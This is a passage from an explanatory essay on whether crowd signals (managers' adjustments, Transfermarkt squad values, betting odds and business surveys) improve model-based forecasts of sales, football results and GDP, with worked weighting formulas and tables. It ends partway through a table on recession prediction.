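Much of the evidence on such departures comes from companies that forecast their own sales. Software extrapolates from past sales, and managers who know about a coming promotion or price change then produce their own figure. These studies concern individual managers and small committees, not crowds, but they deal with the same problem of adding human judgement to a model.

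Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared models, managers and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination was more accurate than either alone in all five. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. On average, the combination's R² was 0.09 higher than the better single forecast's, an increase of 16 per cent. This implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65, or a typical error about 11 per cent smaller. They also proposed a simple rule of weighting the model and the manager equally.

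A later study, *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), examined this rule using data from a large pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands. (A SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product in a particular size or package.) About fifty local experts in 37 countries received the software's forecasts and then made their own. On average, the best combination gave the model and the expert about equal weight, though the best weight varied a lot between experts.

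Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, studied pharmaceutical experts in 35 countries. The experts' forecasts were at best as accurate as the model's and more often worse, because the experts gave their own contribution too much weight. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since an expert can be right about the direction of a change and still exaggerate its size. If the software forecasts sales of 600 and the expert raises this to 700, the half-and-half rule halves the expert's adjustment and gives 650.

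Whether an adjustment helps depends partly on its size and direction. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and one retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction, probably because planners were optimistic. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that planners need nerve to make a large change and so do it only when they have good information, whereas many small changes were just tinkering.

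An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the errors at the three manufacturers as a percentage of actual sales:

| Adjustment | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 |

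Upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a few of them made the forecast much worse. Over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the mean error fell by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward adjustments, it would apparently have fallen by about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin give a figure of more than 20 points, but that appears to be the average gain on the downward adjustments alone rather than over all the forecasts.

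Fildes and colleagues also tested the half-and-half rule on later data they had held back. Halving the manufacturers' upward adjustments gave a median error of 18.1 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for the full adjustment and 21.0 per cent for none. The rule did not reliably improve downward adjustments, which were more often too small than too large.

At the retailer, upward adjustments seemed to double the mean error, from 32 to 65 per cent. But the planners were often estimating the stock needed to avoid running out, which is more than the shop expects to sell. The same confusion can arise with a crowd if people answer a slightly different question from the one the model answers.

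Economic forecasters adjust their models too. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared forecasts from the same models with and without the forecasters' adjustments. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

### How much weight does a crowd deserve?

An analyst with a long record of past forecasts can calculate the best weight. Suppose neither the model nor the crowd is biased, their errors have standard deviations M and C, and the correlation between the errors is r. If the crowd gets weight w and the model gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is:

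(1 − w)²M² + w²C² + 2w(1 − w)rMC

The value of w that makes this as small as possible is:

best weight on the crowd = (M² − rMC) / (M² + C² − 2rMC)

This is the formula used earlier for weighting two judges. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The bottom of the fraction is positive unless the two forecasts always make the same error, so the weight is positive whenever M² is larger than rMC, which means r is smaller than M/C. This is always true when the crowd is more accurate than the model. A less accurate crowd should get weight only if its errors are different enough from the model's.

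Suppose the model has a typical error of 2.0 and the crowd 2.5, so M/C is 0.8. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the crowd is (4 − 2.5)/(4 + 6.25 − 5), or 0.29. The combined forecast has a typical error of 1.89, which is better than the model's even though the crowd is worse on its own. The table shows how this depends on the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the crowd | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error with equal weights |
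|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.98 | 2.08 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 1.95 | 2.19 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the crowd adds nothing. A crowd that copied the model's forecast and added unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 would produce the same numbers. At 0.9, the crowd tends to exaggerate the model's errors, so the best combination gives it a negative weight, which moves the combined forecast away from the crowd's. Few analysts would trust a negative weight in practice, because a small change in the estimated correlation removes it.

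A weight of 0.29 means that when the crowd's forecast is 1 unit above the model's, the outcome is on average 0.29 units above the model's forecast. If the crowd adds nothing, the outcome is on average no further above the model's forecast when the crowd's forecast is higher than the model's than when it is lower.

### Tests used in practice

Nobody knows M, C and r exactly, so researchers have to estimate the weight from past cases. The most direct method is to regress the outcomes on both forecasts:

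outcome = a + b × model's forecast + c × crowd's forecast + error

If c is clearly above zero, the crowd's forecast has information that the model's lacks. If c is close to zero and b is not, economists say the model's forecast "encompasses" the crowd's, and they call this an encompassing test. For yes-or-no events, the equivalent test is a logistic regression on the log odds of the two forecasts.

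*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes three versions of the regression that Granger and Ramanathan compared in 1984. One leaves out the constant a, another forces b and c to add up to one, and the third has no restrictions. If a is left out and b and c add up to one, c is the weight in the formula above. The unrestricted version also corrects for bias, and Granger and Ramanathan showed that it has the lowest mean squared error. This is guaranteed on the cases used to fit the regression, because the other two versions are special cases of the unrestricted one, but it may not be true on new cases.

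Some researchers instead try a range of weights for the mix, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and keep the one with the best score. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, did this with market prices and a combination of influenza models. The method works with any score, including ones for which no simple formula exists, but different scores can favour different weights.

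When a machine-learning model has many inputs, researchers often report each variable's importance. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025), for example, compares variable importance across models that predict American recessions from 122 monthly series. One common measure is how much the model's accuracy falls when one input's values are randomly shuffled. This measures how much the model relies on the input, not what the input adds. If a betting price and a team rating contain the same information, a model may rely on both, and shuffling either will reduce its accuracy, even though removing the price and refitting the model would not. The better test is to fit the model with and without the crowd signal and compare the errors on new cases.

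If the crowd signal is a market price, researchers can check whether a model would make money by betting against it. This tests whether the model adds information to the crowd's forecast, rather than the reverse, and the bookmaker's margin makes the test demanding. In the earlier example, odds of 2.50 corresponded to a probability of 37.7 per cent after removing the margin. If a model puts the probability at 45 per cent and the true figure is halfway between the two, betting on the model's advice earns about 3.4 on average for every 100 staked. If the true figure is only a fifth of the way from 37.7 to 45 per cent, the bettor loses about 2.1 on average, even though the model still deserves some weight.

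Finally, researchers can look at which forecast moves towards the other before the outcome is known. Crosier used two regressions on hourly data to measure how far an official temperature forecast moved towards the market's figure at its next update, and how far the market moved when the official forecast changed. If the official forecast keeps moving towards the market, the market probably had the information first. This test gives many observations per event. But a forecast with random errors that disappear at the next update will tend to move towards any sensible number, so researchers also need to check the forecasts against the final outcomes.

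### How these tests mislead

A crowd can look useful because the model is poor. Suppose the crowd has a typical error of 2.5 and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those of any model. The crowd should get no weight when combined with the model with a typical error of 2.0, but a weight of 0.92 when combined with an older model with a typical error of 3.0.

Some of the sales forecasts had this problem. At the retailer, the software had a higher mean error than simply assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's. Among the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners lowered, the software's mean error was 46.9 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent for assuming no change from the previous month. The planners' mean error was much lower, at 26.6 per cent, but part of their improvement came from correcting bad software. Franses and Legerstee (2013), in *Do statistical forecasting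 models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, found that experts' knowledge did not on average correspond to variables missing from the models, and that adding the experts' past judgements helped when the model performed poorly.

Timing can also favour the crowd. If the model ran on Monday and the price comes from Friday, the crowd may be more accurate only because it had four more days of news, and running the model again on Friday might remove the difference. Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's score over its whole life, including days after the models' forecasts were due. This helped the market, so it can't explain a bad result, but it would have made a good one hard to interpret. An analyst can make the opposite mistake by giving the model revised statistics that nobody had at the time. Dudley and Magdaleno used archived copies of the official case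 counts to avoid this in their measles comparison.

Fitting the weights on the same cases used to judge them makes almost any crowd look useful. In the pharmaceutical data, the combination beat both the model and the expert in 89 per cent of 444 comparisons. But the researchers had tried 21 weights for each combination and kept the one that did best on the same sales figures. Since the 21 weights included 0 and 1, the chosen combination could not do worse than the model or the expert alone. With 16 events and one freely chosen weight, a crowd that adds nothing will on average appear to lower the mean squared error by about 6 per cent. Using that weight on new events will tend to make the forecasts worse.

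The remedy is to test out of sample, on data that were not used for fitting. Crosier recalculated the weights every day using only earlier days. Billakanti and Shin fitted their models to data from 1960 to 1989, made their first forecast for January 1990, then added one month of data at a time and re-estimated everything. Blattberg and Hoch's cross-validation serves the same purpose, so their result is more convincing than the 89 per cent figure.

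Even weights estimated in this way contain noise. Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages forecast better than combinations with estimated weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle (*Corrected Forecast Combinations*, 2026). Reporting the simple average as well is a useful check, but it can hide a real contribution from the crowd. In the table above, with a correlation of 0.7, equal weights make the forecast worse than the model alone, although the crowd should get a weight of 0.15.

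With few events, a test can easily miss a useful crowd or make a useless one look useful. In the worked example, where the best weight is 0.29, an estimate from 16 independent events has a standard error of about 0.21, so estimates between about −0.1 and 0.7 would be unsurprising. With 100 events, the standard error falls to about 0.08. Dudley and Magdaleno had 16 influenza markets, so a best weight of zero in a sample of that size would not rule out a modest contribution from the crowd.

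The number of independent events is often smaller than the number of observations. Billakanti and Shin tested their models on 420 months, including 36 recession months that came from only four recessions. Forecasts for different cities on the same day can also share errors, because one cold front may cross several cities. Crosier therefore averaged the results across cities and treated each date as one observation.

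A crowd may also get its information from published models that the analyst has left out. Suppose traders read a public forecast and bet accordingly. The price will deserve some weight if the analyst's model omits that forecast, but it will add nothing once the forecast is included. Crosier points out that traders can read all the public weather forecasts before they bet, so a price that uses them well should be at least as accurate as any one of them. Beating each forecast separately is therefore weak evidence that traders know anything new. Crosier also compared the price with a weighted combination of all six public forecasts. Even a price that only repeats published models can be useful to someone who lacks access to them or the time to combine them.

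## Does crowd opinion add to match statistics in football?

Football is a good place to test crowd signals because every result is on record and two signals, bookmakers' odds and Transfermarkt player values, are easy to look up. For national teams, there is good evidence that player values predict results better than ratings based only on past results. It is much less clear that player values add anything to a model that already includes the odds.

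### How Transfermarkt values a player

Transfermarkt members who think a player's value is too high or too low can propose another figure and argue for it in the site's forums, where moderators post guidelines on what to consider. According to Zeileis (2026), in *Football meets machine learning*, experienced members and the site's employees moderate the discussion and consolidate it into one value, although people often describe that value as an average of the members' estimates. Members can read each other's arguments, so their errors are probably correlated.

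Much of the debate is about recorded facts. Di Domizio, Caruso and Frick studied players in Italy's top division from 2007 to 2017 and found that values increased with goals, assists and minutes played, and rose then fell with age. Other influences are harder to find in match statistics. Baan (2016), in *The wisdom of crowds and football players*, cites a 2014 study by Herm and colleagues in which members judged players mainly on age, precision, scoring, assertiveness and flexibility.

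Nobody designed these values to forecast matches, but squad totals can be used that way. Before the 2024 European Championship, for example, England's squad was valued at 1.52 billion euros and France's at 1.23 billion. Valuing one player at a time may even help, because Transfermarkt members need not think about any particular match. The football bettors described earlier had to pick a side against a point spread, and they did badly.

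### Peeters's test on national teams

Peeters (2018), in *Testing the Wisdom of Crowds in the field*, found that forecasts of international matches based on squad values were more accurate than those based on either of two standard measures of team strength, the official FIFA ranking and the Elo rating. The Elo rating moves points from the loser to the winner after every match, and moves more when the result is a surprise. Betting on the forecasts based on squad values led to sizeable gains.

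Wang (2015), in *Modelling Association Football (Soccer) Results Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, describes a 2014 draft of Peeters's paper and reuses its data with a few additions. The resulting set has 1,048 competitive internationals from 2008 to 2014, of which 806 were between European teams. Peeters's draft used a model called an ordered probit, which gives each match an index:

index = home advantage + β × (log of team A's value − log of team B's value) + noise

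Team A wins if the index is above a threshold γ, loses if it is below −γ, and draws otherwise. The analyst chooses the home advantage, β and γ that make the actual results most likely. Suppose the first two terms add up to 0.5, γ is 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Team A then has a 58 per cent chance of winning, a 21 per cent chance of drawing and a 21 per cent chance of losing. Because the model uses logarithms, only the ratio of the two squads' values matters. A squad worth 400 million euros has the same advantage over one worth 200 million as a squad worth 40 million has over one worth 20 million.

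In the draft, this model also predicted results better than bookmakers' odds. But Wang points out that Peeters had fitted the model to the same matches, while the bookmakers had to set their odds beforehand. The betting gains in the published paper are better evidence, because a profit requires enough new information to overcome the bookmaker's margin. This assumes that a bettor could have calculated the forecasts at the time. Bookmakers can read Transfermarkt too, so the same strategy may not have worked since.

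The crowd was far from representative. In October 2013, more than 70 per cent of members supported clubs in Germany's top three divisions. Peeters found no evidence in data on individual members' preferences that wishful thinking made the values less accurate. In the Erasmus University Rotterdam interview *England favoured by football fans to win the European Championship*, Peeters said that fans' favouritism towards their own clubs "evens out reasonably well". This is plausible for national teams, which usually draw their players from many clubs.

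Favouritism towards a country doesn't cancel out in this way. Wang reports that Peeters's draft found Turkish players were generally overvalued, probably because people of Turkish descent are Germany's largest ethnic minority. About 6 per cent of members supported Turkish clubs. This error hardly changes the average accuracy because it affects one team among dozens, but it matters to anyone forecasting Turkey's matches.

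The crowd may also know less about some teams than others. In Wang's models, squad values accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in goal difference in matches between European teams, but 47 per cent over all matches. Wang attributes this to members paying less attention to players in less popular leagues. European qualifiers could also be easier to predict because they include many mismatches. But the models' lead over the bookmakers was about twice as large in the European matches, which is easier to explain by members' attention than by mismatches.

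Wang also found that members seem to overvalue forwards. A given percentage rise in the average value of a team's defenders and goalkeeper was associated with about seven times as much improvement in goal difference as the same rise for its forwards. Part of that gap arises because a team fields about five players in defence and goal but only about two forwards, and the ratio per player is a little under three. An analyst could correct for this by weighting positions differently, but the models that did so fitted the results no better than the model using a simple average.

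### Why national teams should benefit most

National teams play few matches. In *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020*, Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2021) rated teams on eight years of internationals, which included 6,953 matches between 282 teams, or about six a year for each team. They gave a match played three years ago half the weight of one played today, so an average team's eight-year record counted as much as about 22 current matches. A club in a league of 20 teams plays 38 league matches in a single season.

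Many of the players in those old internationals have since left the team. A rating based on internationals leaves out the dozens of club matches their successors may have played in the past year. Transfermarkt members value players mainly on their performances for their clubs, so their valuations reflect those matches. Economists who forecast club matches can also measure player quality by the wage bill, but Peeters notes that national teams don't have one.

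So market values may outperform Elo ratings mostly because they contain information from club football, not because fans know something that statistics miss. Recorded data can provide some of the same information. Groll and colleagues also used "plus-minus" ratings, which are calculated by dividing each club and international match into periods during which the same players were on the pitch. A regression then estimates how much each player's presence changed the goal difference, after allowing for teammates, opponents, age and league. The real test of fans' opinions is whether market values still improve a model that already includes these ratings.

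### Bookmakers' odds

Bookmakers set their first odds using their own experts and models, then change them as bets come in, so the odds reflect both professional and public judgement. Bookmakers have a strong reason to use all the available information, because they lose money to anyone who notices that their odds are badly wrong.

Odds on who will win a tournament measure luck in the draw as well as strength. Before Euro 2020, 19 bookmakers on average gave Hungary a 0.2 per cent chance of the title, as low as any team's, but Hungary had landed in a group with France, Germany and Portugal. Groll and colleagues separated the two effects. They removed the bookmakers' margins, which had a median of 17.3 per cent, and averaged the log odds for each team. They then gave each team an ability score and assumed that:

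probability that A beats B = A's ability / (A's ability + B's ability)

So a team with an ability of 2 would beat a team with an ability of 1 two times out of three. They simulated the tournament 100,000 times and adjusted the abilities until each team's simulated chance of winning the title matched the bookmakers'. Hungary's ability ranked 20th of the 24 teams, ahead of Scotland, Finland, Slovakia and North Macedonia.

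### Models that mix everything

Groll, Zeileis and their co-authors combine these abilities with ratings from past internationals, the plus-minus ratings, market values and facts such as the FIFA ranking and national income in what they call a hybrid model. Their preferred version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees. Each tree sorts past matches by differences between the two teams and predicts how many goals each side will score. If the forest predicts 1.5 goals for one team and 1.0 for the other, the standard formula for random counts gives the first team a 49 per cent chance of winning, 26 per cent of drawing and 25 per cent of losing.

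In the model for Euro 2020, market value was the most important predictor and bookmaker ability came second. This ranking comes from the shuffling measure described in the previous section, so it shows how heavily the forest relied on market values, but not whether it would have been less accurate without them. The bookmaker abilities probably contain much of the same information. *Who is Gonna Win the European Championship*, a study by the think tank cep, found that squad values closely tracked the betting odds for Euro 2024.

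The oldest market values may also reflect hindsight. Groll and colleagues trained the forest on the four European Championships from 2004 to 2016, but Transfermarkt's archive begins in October 2004, after the first of them had ended. They call their 2004 values a rough approximation. If members had already raised the values of players who did well at that tournament, market value would look more important in the model than it was.

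In the same paper, the researchers tested accuracy more directly. They left out one tournament at a time, fitted four kinds of model to the other three, and predicted the matches they had left out. They compared the predictions with bookmakers' odds on each match. The last column of the table shows the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score but accounts for a draw lying between a win and a defeat. Lower scores are better.

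| Forecast | Correct results out of 144 | Average probability given to the actual result | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (preferred version) | 70 | 0.382 | 0.213 |
| Random forest (standard version) | 66 | 0.372 | 0.216 |
| Boosted trees | 70 | 0.380 | 0.217 |
| Penalised regression | 66 | 0.379 | 0.210 |
| Bookmakers' match odds | 71 | 0.400 | 0.203 |

The bookmakers did best on all three measures, although every model used market values, match records and the bookmakers' own pre-tournament odds. The bookmakers had two advantages. They set match odds a few days before each game, when they knew about injuries and earlier results in the tournament, whereas the models used only information from before the tournament. Each model also had to learn how to weigh 17 variables from about 100 matches. So squad values might still improve the match odds if someone combined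 the two, but the table provides no evidence that they would.

### The 2026 World Cup

For the 2026 World Cup, the team trained its model on the World Cups and European Championships from 2006 to 2024 and used odds from 24 bookmakers. University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup* (2026) puts Spain's chance of winning the title at 14.5 per cent, followed by England and France at 12.4 per cent each, Germany at 11.2 per cent, Portugal at 8.9 per cent and Argentina at 8.2 per cent. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final on 19 July with a goal in extra time, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026).

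Spain's victory is very weak evidence for the model. If a rival forecast had given Spain a 10 per cent chance, the victory would favour the model over its rival by a factor of only 1.45. Before the 2022 World Cup, the forecasts gave Brazil the highest chance of winning, about 15 per cent, according to the Technical University of Munich, but Argentina won. Andreas Groll says that the favourite usually has at most a 20 per cent chance, and that it is more informative to ask whether many of the teams expected to go far actually do.

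The differences between the model and the odds are more relevant to whether the model's other data added anything. Zeileis reports that the model ranked Germany fourth, while many bookmakers ranked it seventh, and that bookmakers typically ranked Argentina and Brazil higher than the model did. Argentina's run to the final supports the bookmakers' higher ranking of the team, but this is only one team in one tournament.

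The sports economist Stefan Szymanski ran a simpler comparison. Szymanski, in *World Cup Forecasts*, published two sets of predictions, one based only on Elo ratings and the other only on Transfermarkt squad values. The Elo model made Spain the runaway favourite, while the Transfermarkt model gave Spain, France and England similar chances. After each team had played once, Szymanski compared both models with the odds:

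| Forecast | Most likely result was correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 13 of 24 | 0.241 |
| Transfermarkt values | 13 of 24 | 0.245 |
| Elo ratings | 12 of 24 | 0.262 |

Szymanski calculates the error for a match by adding up the squared gaps between the three probabilities and what happened, dividing by 9 and taking the square root. Szymanski describes the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the worst possible error with this formula is 0.47, and giving each result a one-third chance always produces an error of 0.272. The Elo model did only slightly better than 0.272. It reduced the error from that level by about a third as much as the bookmakers did, and the Transfermarkt model reduced it by about nine tenths as much.

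That is impressive for a model with one number per team, but these are only the first 24 of 104 matches, and Spain winning the tournament fit the Elo model's forecast better. Peeters thinks it takes 3,000 to 4,000 matches to judge a model based on market values, which is about 30 to 40 World Cups. Szymanski also suggests that the Transfermarkt predictions may resemble the odds because of herding. If members and bettors follow each other, squad values may add little information to the odds.

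### Club football

Crowd values look less useful in domestic leagues, which provide enough matches for a proper test. Baan predicted 3,198 matches in the top English, German and Spanish divisions from 2013 to 2016, picking the team with the more valuable squad after multiplying the home team's value by 2.15 to allow for home advantage.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always pick the home team | 45.8% |
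| Elo ratings | 51.3% |
| Transfermarkt values | 52.6% |
| Average betting odds | Almost 54% |

The betting odds did better than the Transfermarkt values in eight of the nine league seasons, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The values beat Elo in seven of the nine, which could be due to chance. The comparison also seems unfair to Elo, which picked home teams in exactly half of the matches, although home teams won 46 per cent and away teams only 30 per cent. A proper allowance for home advantage would probably have improved its predictions. A second thesis, *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2016), used market values to forecast English Premier League matches and found that they did not outperform models based on Elo ratings.

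This is consistent with squad values helping mainly by making up for a lack of match data. A club's recent results already show how well its players perform together, so fans' opinions of those players add less.

Asking fans directly doesn't clearly produce better forecasts. *Consensus, Diversity and the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) collected predictions of the final Premier League table over two seasons and compared them with those of pundits, football blogs and betting odds. The results led its authors to question the wisdom of crowds and to suggest that crowds are not good at predicting the unexpected. But two final tables are a small sample, and other crowd signals may contain information that the odds miss. *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* cites two studies in which bettors could have used the tone of Twitter posts to profit on Premier League matches.

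### Does it matter if the values are wrong?

The economists Dennis Coates and Petr Parshakov compared Transfermarkt values with the fees clubs paid. HSE Perm's *Crowdsourced ratings of football players are underestimated*, a summary from their research institute, reports that the values were usually too low, by an amount that depended on the league and the player's prestige. Prockl and Frick's *Information Precision in Online Communities* looked instead at salaries in North America's Major League Soccer and found that the values were a very good guide to them.

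Some of these errors don't affect a match forecast. If every value is 20 per cent too low, the ratio between any two squads stays the same, and so does the forecast. Errors that differ between leagues are more harmful. Suppose two equally good squads are each worth 200 million euros, but members undervalue one squad's league by 30 per cent and the other's by 10 per cent. Their listed values are then 140 and 180 million, and the model wrongly makes the second team the favourite.

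Even an exact estimate of a player's transfer fee would be an imperfect measure of his current strength, because fees also reflect future years. Clubs pay extra for a promising 19-year-old who may play well for another decade, while a 34-year-old who is better today may cost very little. This matters less when both squads have a similar mix of ages, and a model can partly correct for it by including age as a variable.

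### Forecasting from names people recognise

Name recognition is a much cruder crowd signal, which requires no opinions about quality. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2011), in *The wisdom of ignorant crowds*, asked people which names they recognised and predicted that the better-known side would win. If 80 people out of 100 have heard of one player and 35 have heard of the opponent, the forecast is a win for the first. The method works because successful players and teams get more publicity, so even people who don't follow the sport hear about them. The crowd must include some people who don't recognise every name, because those who do can't help to separate the two sides.

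Across several football and tennis tournaments, these forecasts were about as accurate as ones based on official rankings. Herzog and Hertwig also found that adding recognition improved forecasts based on the rankings but not those based on betting odds. Baan cites a less favourable study by Pachur and Biele (2007), in which recognition predicted European Championship matches better than chance but no better than experts did.

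## Do surveys and markets add to official economic statistics?

Official economic statistics come out weeks after the period they cover. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, publishes its main early estimate of the euro area's gross domestic product (GDP) about 45 days after the quarter ends. Central banks can't wait that long to set interest rates, so their economists estimate the current quarter's growth from the data already published, which they call nowcasting.

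### Why surveys arrive first

Business surveys ask managers whether output has risen, fallen or stayed the same. If 45 per cent report a rise and 25 per cent a fall, the survey's balance is +20. Surveys come out sooner than official statistics because managers can answer before they have closed their books and the organisers only have to count the answers, while a statistics office has to collect and check actual amounts, which it often revises later. In Britain, according to *Nowcasting GDP at the Bank of England* (Moreira, 2025), the purchasing managers' survey for the first month of a quarter typically comes out about 110 days before the quarter's GDP figure. The official estimate of output in the same month comes out about 60 days before the GDP figure.

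Surveys can improve a nowcast simply because they come out before the official statistics. They may also contain information that the statistics never include, such as managers' plans for next month or conditions in industries that the monthly figures leave out. If their only advantage is being early, they lose their value once the official data are out.

### What if the official figures came out at once?

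Basselier, de Antonio Liedo and Langenus tried to separate the two advantages in *Nowcasting real economic activity in the euro area* (2017), a National Bank of Belgium study. They collected 34 series that financial news calendars regularly list, including business and consumer surveys, industrial production, factory orders and retail sales. They took the figures from the original press releases, so their model used the same figures that forecasters had at the time.

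The model predicts every release before it appears. The "news" in a release is the gap between the published figure and this prediction, so a rise in industrial production counts as bad news if the model predicted a bigger one. The model then revises its GDP nowcast by the news multiplied by a weight. The weight is higher for series that move closely with the economy and lower for those that repeat what earlier releases showed. Basselier and colleagues ranked the series by how far typical news from each one moves the nowcast.

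Surveys dominated the ranking. The purchasing managers' index for manufacturing, the European Commission's business climate indicator and the German Ifo surveys had some of the largest effects. The main consumer confidence indicators had almost no effect. Industrial production ranked fifth for the euro area and twelfth for Germany. A typical surprise in the first purchasing managers' index of a quarter moved the growth estimate by about 0.06 percentage points.

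Basselier and colleagues then treated the hard data as if they came out at the end of the month they describe. Euro area industrial production became much more influential, and German production became about as influential as the purchasing managers' index. But the surveys together still had a larger effect than the hard data. The surveys also kept a significant influence when the researchers used fully revised hard data and tried to predict revised GDP. This is odd, because statisticians say they calculate revised GDP from hard data alone. Basselier and colleagues suggest that statisticians may try to stay close to their first estimate, or let the surveys influence their judgement where the hard data have gaps.

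The ranking shows only how much the model relies on each series, and the total for surveys also depends on how many of them are in the dataset. The same study gives more direct evidence that a crowd adds information by comparing the model's forecast with the average forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The day before the official estimate, the two were about equally accurate. Encompassing tests indicated that each contained information the other lacked, so a combination should be more accurate than either.

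### Calm periods and crises

Kurz-Kim (2018), in *A note on the predictive power of survey data*, published by Germany's central bank, reached a less favourable result for the same economy. He used 115 monthly series, 38 of them surveys, to nowcast euro area growth in the 25 quarters from late 2010 to 2016. Over the whole period, adding surveys to the other data made almost no difference. He then separated the euro crisis, up to mid-2013, from the calmer years that followed. The table gives his mean squared errors when he treats all the data for a month as available at once.

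| Period | Month of the quarter | Surveys alone | Other data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis (11 quarters) | First | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| | Second | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| | Third | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Calm (14 quarters) | First | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Second | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Third | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

In the calm years, surveys alone were about as accurate as the other data, and adding them lowered the error in all three months. In the crisis, surveys alone did very badly. A likely reason is that a balance reflects how many firms are cutting output but not how much they cut. If every firm cuts output, the balance is −100 whether they cut it by 1 per cent or by 10.

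Nowcasts based on surveys alone were inaccurate in the crisis, but in the third month, adding surveys reduced the mean squared error from 0.33 to 0.13, the largest improvement in the table. This improvement appears only in squared errors, which depend heavily on a few big misses. By average absolute error, adding surveys made the crisis nowcasts slightly worse in every month.

The design also makes these numbers less reliable. For each set of data, Kurz-Kim tried 250,000 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest error on the same quarters he used to evaluate the forecasts. In the first month, the error with all the data was 0.30 over the whole period, but 0.21 in the crisis and 0.15 in the calm years. An overall average can't be higher than the averages of both its parts, so he probably chose new settings for each period. With only 11 and 14 quarters in the two periods, the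 low errors could owe a lot to luck.

Kurz-Kim also used revised statistics, which no forecaster had at the time. Heinisch, in *Should Forecasters Use Real-Time Data to Evaluate Leading Indicator Models*, tested whether this matters for Germany. Models based on different indicators ranked much the same with revised data as with real-time data. But in finding the best mix of hard and soft data, using revised figures could make surveys look less useful than they were. Kurz-Kim may therefore have underestimated the surveys, though it is hard to say by how much.

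### Changing the weights as data arrive

The Bank of England's method lets the weight on surveys change as official data come in. It uses monthly GDP as the hard data and nine indicators from four business surveys as the soft data. Moreira explains that the model makes a separate nowcast from each indicator. It then averages the nine survey nowcasts, giving more weight to those that have recently been accurate. A regression on past quarters sets the weights on this average and on the monthly GDP nowcast, and the model re-estimates these weights for each stage of the quarter.

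In the example for late 2024, the weight on surveys fell from 100 per cent 180 days before the GDP figure to about 80 per cent at 90 days, roughly 50 per cent at 60 days and little more than 10 per cent at 30 days. In tests covering 2005 to 2019, the typical error fell from about 0.4 percentage points at 180 days to 0.3 at 90 days and 0.1 at 30 days.

Surveys lose their weight so quickly partly because of how quarterly growth is calculated. It is the change in average output from the previous quarter, so growth in the final month affects only one of the three months being averaged. If output grows by 0.3 per cent in that month, the quarter's growth rises by 0.1 percentage points. By 30 days before publication, the Bank has official figures for everything except that month, so surveys can help predict only a small part of the quarter's growth.

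This suggests that British surveys help mostly because they come out early. But monthly GDP is unusually hard to improve on, because it measures almost the same thing as the figure the Bank is trying to predict. The euro area models had no such series, which may be why surveys kept more of their influence there.

### Do gloomy surveys predict recessions?

In mid-2022, American consumer sentiment fell to historic lows while employment stayed strong and GDP kept growing. Commentators called this a "vibecession". Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested whether such gloom helps predict recessions. *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* compares models based on hard data, on soft data and on both.

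The hard data were over 130 series on output, jobs, housing, prices, interest rates and financial markets. There were only nine soft series. Six came from the University of Michigan's survey of households, which asks about their finances, business conditions, large purchases and unemployment. The other three measured the tone of economic news, the tone of the Federal Reserve's reports from local businesses, and newspaper mentions of policy uncertainty. For every month from August 1999, the researchers rebuilt the models with the data available at the time and estimated the chance of a recession within the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months.

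If any probability of at least 25 per cent counts as a warning, the soft-data model gave 87 warnings at the six-month horizon, of which 23 were right. The hard-data model gave 34, of which 17 were right. A recession followed within six months for 43 of the months studied, so the soft-data model identified just over half of those months and the hard-data model identified 40 per cent.

To compare the models without choosing a warning threshold, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues ranked the months by predicted recession risk. Their score is roughly the average share of warnings that are correct as the threshold falls and the warnings cover more of the recession months. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.14 at the six-month horizon.

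| Horizon | Hard data | Soft data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.768 |
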